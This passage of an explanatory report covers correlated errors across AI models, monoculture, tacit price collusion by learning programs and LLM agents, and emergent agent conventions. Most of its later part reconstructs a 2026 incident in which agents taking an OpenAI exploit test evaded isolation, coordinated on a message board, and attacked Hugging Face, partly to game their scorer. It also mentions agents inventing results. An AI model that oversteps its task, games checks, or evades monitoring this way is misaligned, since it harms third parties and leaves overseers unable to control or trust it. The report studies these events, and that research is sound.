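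Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company, architecture and size. When one Google model and one from the company Writer both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

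Some wrong answers are more tempting than others to both people and models, so agreement above chance does not prove that two models share a defect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applies a stricter test that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain options. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option in 10 of their 15 joint errors (67 per cent), compared with the 31 per cent that those tendencies alone would predict. Another GPT and Claude pair had only 12 joint errors, and its result was not statistically significant. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, including one where they all gave the same answer, which could mean that the answer key is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies a still stricter test, comparing each pair's matching errors with how often other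 models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

The way researchers run a test can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, asked whether errors on different questions tend to occur together, as they should if the questions depend on the same missing knowledge. Within one model, the study detected no such pattern until all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same set of worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model. Whether errors occur together across questions is a different issue from whether two models choose the same wrong answer, but these results are a reason to be cautious about small effects. They also suggest that a prompt template copied by many operators could itself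 be a shared component.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A court that polled several models for safety would therefore benefit much less than it would if their errors were independent.

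Choosing a different leading supplier may not make errors much more independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that picked the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Among several of Google's Gemini models it was 0.40. Between leading models and models with freely downloadable weights it was only 0.07. If two judges each err in 10 per cent of cases, both err in 1 per cent of cases when their errors are independent, in 1.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.07, and in 4.8 per cent at 0.42.

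The evidence that better models are more alike is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave each model a deviation score on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of the weaker group were strongly correlated (0.90 on average). Sixty-two tasks are few compared with the thousands of questions used by Kim, Garg and colleagues, but the result shows that how similar models appear depends a good deal on the choice of task and measure.

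Models from different companies can make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left the figure almost unchanged. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. All forecasters will err in the same direction when an event surprises everybody, so a fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same questions.

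These figures all concern everyday mistakes. They don't measure the chance that a bad update or an outage disables two suppliers at once. That chance may be low even if the suppliers' models misread the same legal rule.

### How alike is what they write?

Most requests to an AI agent have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They represented the meaning of each response numerically and scored the similarity of pairs of responses, with 1 as the maximum. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river.

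These scores looked striking because Jiang and colleagues compared them with a weak baseline, responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs score about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

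Schaeffer and colleagues also gave the metaphor request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 responses. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither group had a reliable sample of human answers, so the studies can't show that models' answers are less varied than people's. Rewording the request alone made the responses measurably more varied. In the benefits example, claimants' agents could independently draft appeals similar enough to trigger the agency's fraud filter.

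### How a more accurate algorithm can lower overall welfare

Shared models can cause harm even without a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank candidates using its own evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. The paper proves that, for a broad class of ranking errors, at some level of accuracy each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

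A small case shows how. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. In a firm's own ranking, every pair in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely, so the best candidate comes first 57 per cent of the time. The shared algorithm errs slightly less: each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46, and the best candidate comes first 60 per cent of the time. The average value of the person each firm hires is then:

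| | Firm using its own ranking | Firm using the shared ranking | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 2.241 each | | 4.483 |
| One of each | 2.229 | 2.277 | 4.506 |
| Both use the shared one | | 2.236 each | 4.472 |

Switching from its own ranking to the algorithm raises a firm's result from 2.241 to 2.277 if its rival still uses its own ranking, and from 2.229 to 2.236 if the rival has already switched. Both firms therefore switch, and both end up with 2.236, below the 2.241 they started from. When the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second takes the candidate the algorithm ranked second, even if that ranking is mistaken. A firm using its own ranking judges the two remaining candidates afresh and may notice that the first firm overlooked the best one.

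The loss here is about 0.25 per cent, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is best read as a proof that better accuracy does not guarantee a better overall result. It does not show that the damage is usually large.

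### When every door closes on the same person

Total welfare can look high even when every system fails the same few people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern "outcome homogenisation" and measures it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share that independent errors would produce. In the example of the three bodies, that is 10 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent, or 100. In the paper's experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) and depended on how the model was adapted.

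Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. Suppose 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews the top quarter of its own list. If the lists were random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent would get none. When the firms used a mixture of models, about 20 per cent still got none. Using different models therefore removed most of the overlap but left a substantial part. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been plainly unsuited to the job, so the 20 per cent figure is not a count of wrongful exclusions.

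### When one good model beats many poor ones

Defenders of shared models reply that a variety of bad decisions has no value. The hiring simulations by Kim, Garg and colleagues, in which each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job, give them some support. Firms that all used a single randomly chosen model did worst at hiring the best candidates. Firms that used the newest model from each of five companies did best. Those models shared more errors than a random selection, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

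Applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. This smaller advantage helps people who lack the time to apply everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and finds that arguments about people's control over their own prospects support both sides. A single algorithm may leave an applicant less room to work for a better result, but it may also make the system too easy to game.

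How accurate the shared model must be depends on which harm one wants to avoid. If the three bodies with independent error rates of 10 per cent all switch to one model that wrongly refuses only 5 per cent, wrong refusals among 100,000 eligible applicants fall from 30,000 to 15,000. But the number of people whom all three refuse rises from 100 to as many as 5,000. To keep that number at 100, the shared model would need an error rate of 0.1 per cent, one-hundredth that of the systems it replaced. The error rate can be higher if the separate systems already share many errors, as the measurements suggest they often do, because replacing them then removes less protection.

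The hiring results also depend on a fixed number of jobs. A firm that overlooks one good candidate hires another, so the job still goes to someone. Social housing works in a similar way when there are fewer homes than applicants. Disability benefits are different, because refusing one eligible person gives nothing to the next. For such entitlements, the case for one good model is strongest when refused claimants can have the evidence reviewed afresh by someone who does not rely on the same model.

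## Can AI systems learn to coordinate without being told to?

Two AI systems from different suppliers can coordinate without communicating if they interact often enough for each to learn how the other responds. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, where they call it tacit collusion. Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices.

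### Two programs that set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers each used a Q-learning program to set prices. Q-learning is a simple kind of learning software that keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and each situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. Each table therefore covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries.

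In most periods, a program picks the price with the highest entry for the current situation. Sometimes it picks a random price to experiment, and it does this less and less often as time passes. It then observes its profit π and updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (π + δ × best entry in the next situation).

The number α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts compared with present profit. The programs started with no information about costs or demand, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

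Each unit costs 1 to make. If both sellers do the best they can in a single period, given the other's price, each charges about 1.47, which is the competitive price in this market. One owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The demand formula in the study gives one seller's profit per period as follows, on a scale where the two sellers together could sell at most 100 units:

| Seller's own price | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.66 | Rival charges 1.47 |
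|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 33.7 | 20.2 | 11.8 |
| 1.66 | 41.0 | 29.2 | 19.4 |
| 1.47 | 36.6 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

When both charge 1.92, each earns 33.7. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 41.0 in that period, a gain of 7.3. But if the rival responds by going down to 1.47 and both stay there, each earns only 22.2, which is a loss of 11.5 in every later period. The cut is not worth making if

7.3 < 11.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ),

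which holds when δ is above roughly 0.39. A punishment that ends after a few periods can also be enough if δ is high.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of settings. They ended a session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. They measured profit on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. Average profit was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings.

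High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly trained program may miss a profitable cut. The researchers therefore waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Both programs then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it cost the program that made it 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit.

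The high prices also mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. With δ at 0.35, the measure fell to 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse list of available prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, also gained little.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a live market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from price data. Two of the co-authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to crude oil prices,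 and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes dated from the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices often help pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors put the overall increase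 at 9 per cent and the increase in two-station markets at 28 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The result for small markets is the strongest evidence of coordination, because software that merely forecast demand better should benefit a station whether or not its neighbour also used it. Adopters in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This pattern resembles the punishments in the simulations.

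The study can't show whether neighbouring stations bought their pricing programs from the same supplier. If they did, the supplier's program may have used data from both stations to set both prices, which would be coordination through a shared component. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. German law requires stations to publish their prices so that drivers can compare them, and the same data allow a program to detect a competitor's price cut immediately.

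*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research that found signs of tacit collusion in how sellers' programs reprice goods on Amazon. It also cites work in which all sellers' prices rose because some sellers adopted faster pricing technology.

### Language models that set prices

A Q-learning program has to learn each market from scratch, but a language model starts with general knowledge about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 periods. Before setting a price, each copy was given the prices, its own sales and its own profit for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not suggest collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

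Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One version told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and said that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to those of a single owner. When the researchers asked agents with either version whether a lower price sells more, all of them answered yes, so the second version had not supplied any missing knowledge.

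One possible explanation is that agents given the first version wrote more often in their notes about avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the notes with a sentence warning against a price war. The next price rose by about 5 per cent of the mark-up a single owner would charge. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

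In theory, sellers that care less about the future should collude less. Fish and colleagues tried to reduce collusion this way by adding to the second version of the prompt that earlier profit is better than later profit. The average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before.

In February 2026 the team repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the level a single owner would earn. GPT-5.2 therefore still priced above the competitive level, although its profits were further from a single owner's than GPT-4's had been. The agents in all these runs could not send messages. Fish and colleagues cite a separate experiment by the firm Andon Labs in which models that could send messages used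 them to collude.

### Do these results carry over to real markets?

The most common objection to the Q-learning results is how long the programs take to learn. With typical settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 19 months at one price change a minute, or 97 years at one an hour. But prices start to rise well before then, and some of the learning carries over. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, but it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

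Newer programs learn to collude faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more advanced learning method and found that programs can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at one price a minute. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the programs learned to punish price cuts enough to make any one-period cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut could still raise profit, but typically by only hundredths of a per cent. Slow learning is a much weaker objection for language models, whose prices were already high within 300 periods.

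Most of these markets are also very simple. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that nearly all the research concerns two sellers, whereas economic theory and experiments with people both indicate that collusion gets harder as more sellers join. Calvano and colleagues tested several complications in their own market:

| Market | Profit measure |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, steady demand | 85% |
| Two sellers, unpredictable demand | 70 to 80% |
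| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Collusion weakened in every case but did not vanish. Random entry weakened it most, making punishments mild and price cuts often profitable. The researchers tested each complication separately, but a real market may have all of them at once.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that existing studies usually assume identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms will use different models with different goals and degrees of patience. Fish and colleagues tested a mild difference by giving one agent the first version of the instructions and its competitor the second. Both still priced above the competitive level, but the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm that notices this has a reason to adopt the instructions that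 mention undercutting. If all firms did so, prices would fall to the lower of the two levels that Fish and colleagues observed, which was still above the competitive level.

Research on trading programs shows that the result can depend heavily on the algorithm's design. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2024) simulated speculators that use Q-learning programs to trade on private information. Without communicating, the programs kept their profits above the competitive level. In some market conditions, they did so through learned punishments. In others, a shared flaw in learning led them to stop trading aggressively after a few unlucky results. Customers lose in both cases, but an operator who finds such a flaw can earn more by fixing it, whereas a program that faces a credible punishment gains nothing by competing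 harder.

### Shared conventions

Agents can also settle on a common habit when they gain nothing from it except matching each other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list of ten letters. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent sees its own last five games, including its partners' choices, and does not know that it belongs to a larger group.

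In groups of 24, all the agents ended up using the same letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened by the fifteenth group-wide round. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all now several generations old.

Some letters won far more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference at the start. The bias came from how the agents responded to their experience, so tests of single agents would have missed it. Suppose an agent picks M while its partner picks Q, and in the next game picks Q while its partner picks M. In one set of tests, agents with this history chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. Agents with the same history but with the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. M therefore succeeded more often, and agents almost always repeated a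 letter that had just succeeded.

Once a group had agreed on a name, it kept using it until the researchers added a committed minority of agents that always used a different one. If this minority exceeded a critical share of the group, every agent switched to its name. Otherwise, the group settled into a mixture of both names. Earlier theoretical models had put the critical share between 10 and 40 per cent, and experiments with people had found about 25 per cent. Language models have no single threshold. Ashery and colleagues found that it takes a larger minority to overturn a name the group tends to favour than one it tends to avoid.

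*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold also depends on the model and the size of the group. In small groups it can vary substantially between runs, and it levels off only in large ones. A safety margin based on a small test group could therefore be wrong for a larger population. The position of the committed agents may also matter. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes a test that places them at a network's best-connected points, at its least-connected points or at random, to find the smallest share that converts the group in half of 200 runs.

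Critics argued that nobody can distinguish these results from data leakage, since the models may have been repeating material about such games from their training data. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The dispute bears on whether language models can create conventions of their own, but it matters less to an institution that has to deal with the shared behaviour whatever its source.

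In the benefits example, agents at several agencies might exchange case files and gradually start treating an empty income field as "no income". This rule would affect who gets paid, even though nobody had decided on it or published it, and a claimant could hardly challenge it. A claims-handling firm with enough agents could also shift such a rule by always filling in the field its own way. These are extrapolations from a game about letters, in which agents lost only points for a mismatch and every agent in a group ran on the same model.

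### Tenders, auctions and electricity markets

Public bodies buy through tenders, sell licences at auction and oversee markets in which the same few firms compete repeatedly. Their exposure to collusion depends partly on how often the same bidders meet. With a tender every month, Frick's 50,000 periods would take more than 4,000 years, so suppliers' programs could not learn to collude that way from the tenders alone. An electricity market that sets a price every five minutes reaches 50,000 periods in about six months. Collusion between language models is harder to rule out, because an agent that already tends to avoid price wars might bid high from the first tender.

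Fish and colleagues also tested auctions. Two language-model bidders competed repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid what it had bid. Bidders told that lower bids mean higher profits each earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often each earned 0.6 per cent. For a licence worth €1 million to either bidder, the public seller would receive about €770,000 in the first case and €988,000 in the second. The study ran each version only 12 times, and bidders in a real auction usually value the item differently.

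After every round, the bidders in that experiment learned what the winning bid had been, or what bid would have been enough to win. Many public bodies publish the same information to deter corruption, because publication makes it harder for an official to favour a friend. But as with the German petrol prices, it also lets a program detect immediately that a competitor has stopped coordinating.

Suppliers can also collude by dividing up the work. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models deciding how much of several products to sell divided the market between them without direct communication. The equivalent in public purchasing would be firms whose agents each bid seriously in only one region. A public buyer that uses its own AI agent may also face what *Institutional AI* (2026) calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which a sales platform and its sellers separately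 learn tactics that exploit the same biases in shopping agents.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) argues that electricity markets are especially vulnerable to tacit collusion because they tend to have the same few sellers competing repeatedly. It hypothesizes that learning programs could tacitly collude in these markets, and adds that firms might neither intend this nor know about it.

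The main effect on a public institution would be financial. Suppose the benefits agency buys medical assessments from two providers whose agents quote prices every day. If those agents reached the average price from the GPT-5.2 runs instead of the competitive one, the agency would pay 22 per cent more. On a fixed budget, it could buy 18 per cent fewer assessments, and undecided claims would accumulate even though every system was working as designed.

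The agency might have no legal remedy either. Clark and Ershov write that in most jurisdictions a firm does not break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own initiative, because the legal test is communication between competitors. Asking the software does not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no, even though the GPT-4 agents in their experiment had set prices far above the competitive level.

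None of these studies documents a case in which AI systems colluded against a public buyer. The German evidence concerns petrol stations and their private customers. In the American lawsuits that Clark and Ershov mention, plaintiffs allege that landlords coordinated through RealPage, a rent-setting program they shared. Collusion against a public buyer would be hard to detect, however. Calvano and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works and that collusion is difficult to prove from prices alone. Programs that collude tacitly also leave no messages for an investigator to find.

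## What have large groups of AI agents done when they could reach each other?

Unlike the pricing programs, many AI agents can exchange messages. What we know about how large groups of them behave comes mainly from two events in 2026 and a simulated market. During a test at OpenAI, agents that should have worked alone organised an attack on another company. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, more than 100,000 agents wrote millions of posts and comments but conversed very little.

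### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI resumed tests of how well its models can attack software. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. Over the following days, about 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

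*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. It was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

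Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the given weakness does not let an attacker reach the flag. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

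This growth only partly resembles spread by contact. An agent looking for a way around an impossible task could discover the board by itself and read everything on it. Numbers rose again on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more agents. Agents came to the board because they were the same model facing the same kind of obstacle, and they then joined the same projects because of the messages they read there.

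The attack spread through the group faster than the board had grown. After an agent reported a first success against Hugging Face early on 11 July, the share of agents taking part rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the board in that period. This figure excludes the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, so it shows how readily agents joined the attack once they were in the group, but not how many of OpenAI's agents overall would have joined.

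People responded much more slowly. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, 11 days after the first request for help.

### Division of labour and working rules

About ten hours after the board began, another agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining computation budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became a central coordinator. While active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

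Still, nine in ten assignments came from other agents, and different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Removing the best-known coordinator might therefore not have stopped the group. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. But many ordinary participants had stopped too, and the attack had yielded little the agents could use, so the drop does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

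The agents also developed working rules. They adopted fixed names, labelled messages as questions, answers or results, and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep others from interfering with shared resources. Wijk and colleagues traced how one of these habits, the personal mailbox, became common. An agent created the first mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently because the main message list had grown too long. Eight hours after that, a third agent made a mailbox, and a fourth copied it within about seven minutes. By 13 July, agents had used mailboxes for nearly 20,000 messages. Unlike the names in the laboratory naming game, the mailbox solved a practical problem.

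Agents followed the rules unevenly. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another checked how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no objection and replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other. In another case, an agent invited vetoes of a risky step but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

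After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 had published keys by 13 July, although one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Later agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice, so a convention can outlast the agents that started it.

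### Agents that put their own task at risk, and agents that refused

Some experiments could help the group but ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator assigned recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced a risky test, and its record ends there. Another agreed to an experiment, tried to delay it, and went ahead after a third agent argued that the result would help hundreds of others.

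Many volunteers had little to lose, since they had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and their written reasoning shows that they expected to fail because of it. One agent that still hoped to pass cancelled its planned experiment after estimating the risk at more than 10 per cent and the possible benefit at less than 5 per cent.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI writes that some agents "walked away" and quotes two of them. The working rules occasionally restrained the others. When one agent asked whether to email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied.

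None of this stopped the attack, and an agent that left only reduced the group by one. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

### Why the agents joined

The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack lay outside their task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents had worked out within hours how to derive the flag for any task. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Many hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not actually included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

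The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
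| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30 per cent. Far fewer mentioned assignments or helping others. A shared goal therefore seems to have aligned the agents more than orders or loyalty did. But the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, and a model's written reasoning does not always show what caused its action.

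### Two accounts of the same incident

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for the analysis. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under review. They estimate that their data cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The records did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timeline.

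OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed no more than 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their text notes it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

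OpenAI also set the scope of the outside review. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the review covered the events of 7 to 13 July. It left out the next six days, when the agents turned to OpenAI's own networks, and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

The only account of agents communicating during training comes from OpenAI itself, which trains models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool. Its review found rare cases in which agents without the tool learned to communicate through other shared systems, and training then reinforced this. In one case, on 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. During a training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious forms, such as passing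 data to other agents, rose sharply.

An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to erase an earlier message board, and agents started a new one within days. The research model was in training while the earlier board existed, so its agents probably brought the habit of using one with them. Models with different training might not behave this way.

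The accounts also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, as did earlier coverage such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' aim of learning about the scorer. OpenAI's shorter summary describes both motives, and the table suggests that most agents had both.

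OpenAI adds that the agents ran without the safeguards of its public products. In a later test, the model's tendency to break into systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but the result is a reason not to apply the 90 per cent figure to agents in ordinary use.

### What the incident shows about public institutions

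The agents knowingly coordinated and discussed it in writing, but their coordination was unintended in the sense that no designer or operator meant them to work together. The claimants' agents in the benefits example, by contrast, might all file at midnight without knowingly coordinating.

The target was a company, and the incident did not destabilise any public institution. It shows that agents in a real computing environment can find each other, align their actions and cause harm outside that environment. It does not show whether a court or benefits agency could absorb such an event. An outage a few days earlier, on 4 July, may be closer to what a public body would face. Sustained heavy use by agents made a shared software service at OpenAI unavailable. Agents could overload a public body's document store in the same way, even if none of them intended to.

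A single agent can also overstep its limits. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a test environment or inventing results. In June 2026, an agent acting alone accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Restricting the agent can end such an incident, but in July, agents could continue from discoveries that others had posted, even after those others had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability could not have, even in a very long run.

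### Moltbook, the social network for agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, newspapers and technology commentators reported that its agents had founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and started inventing a secret language. Some observers took this as evidence that agents would form a society of their own.

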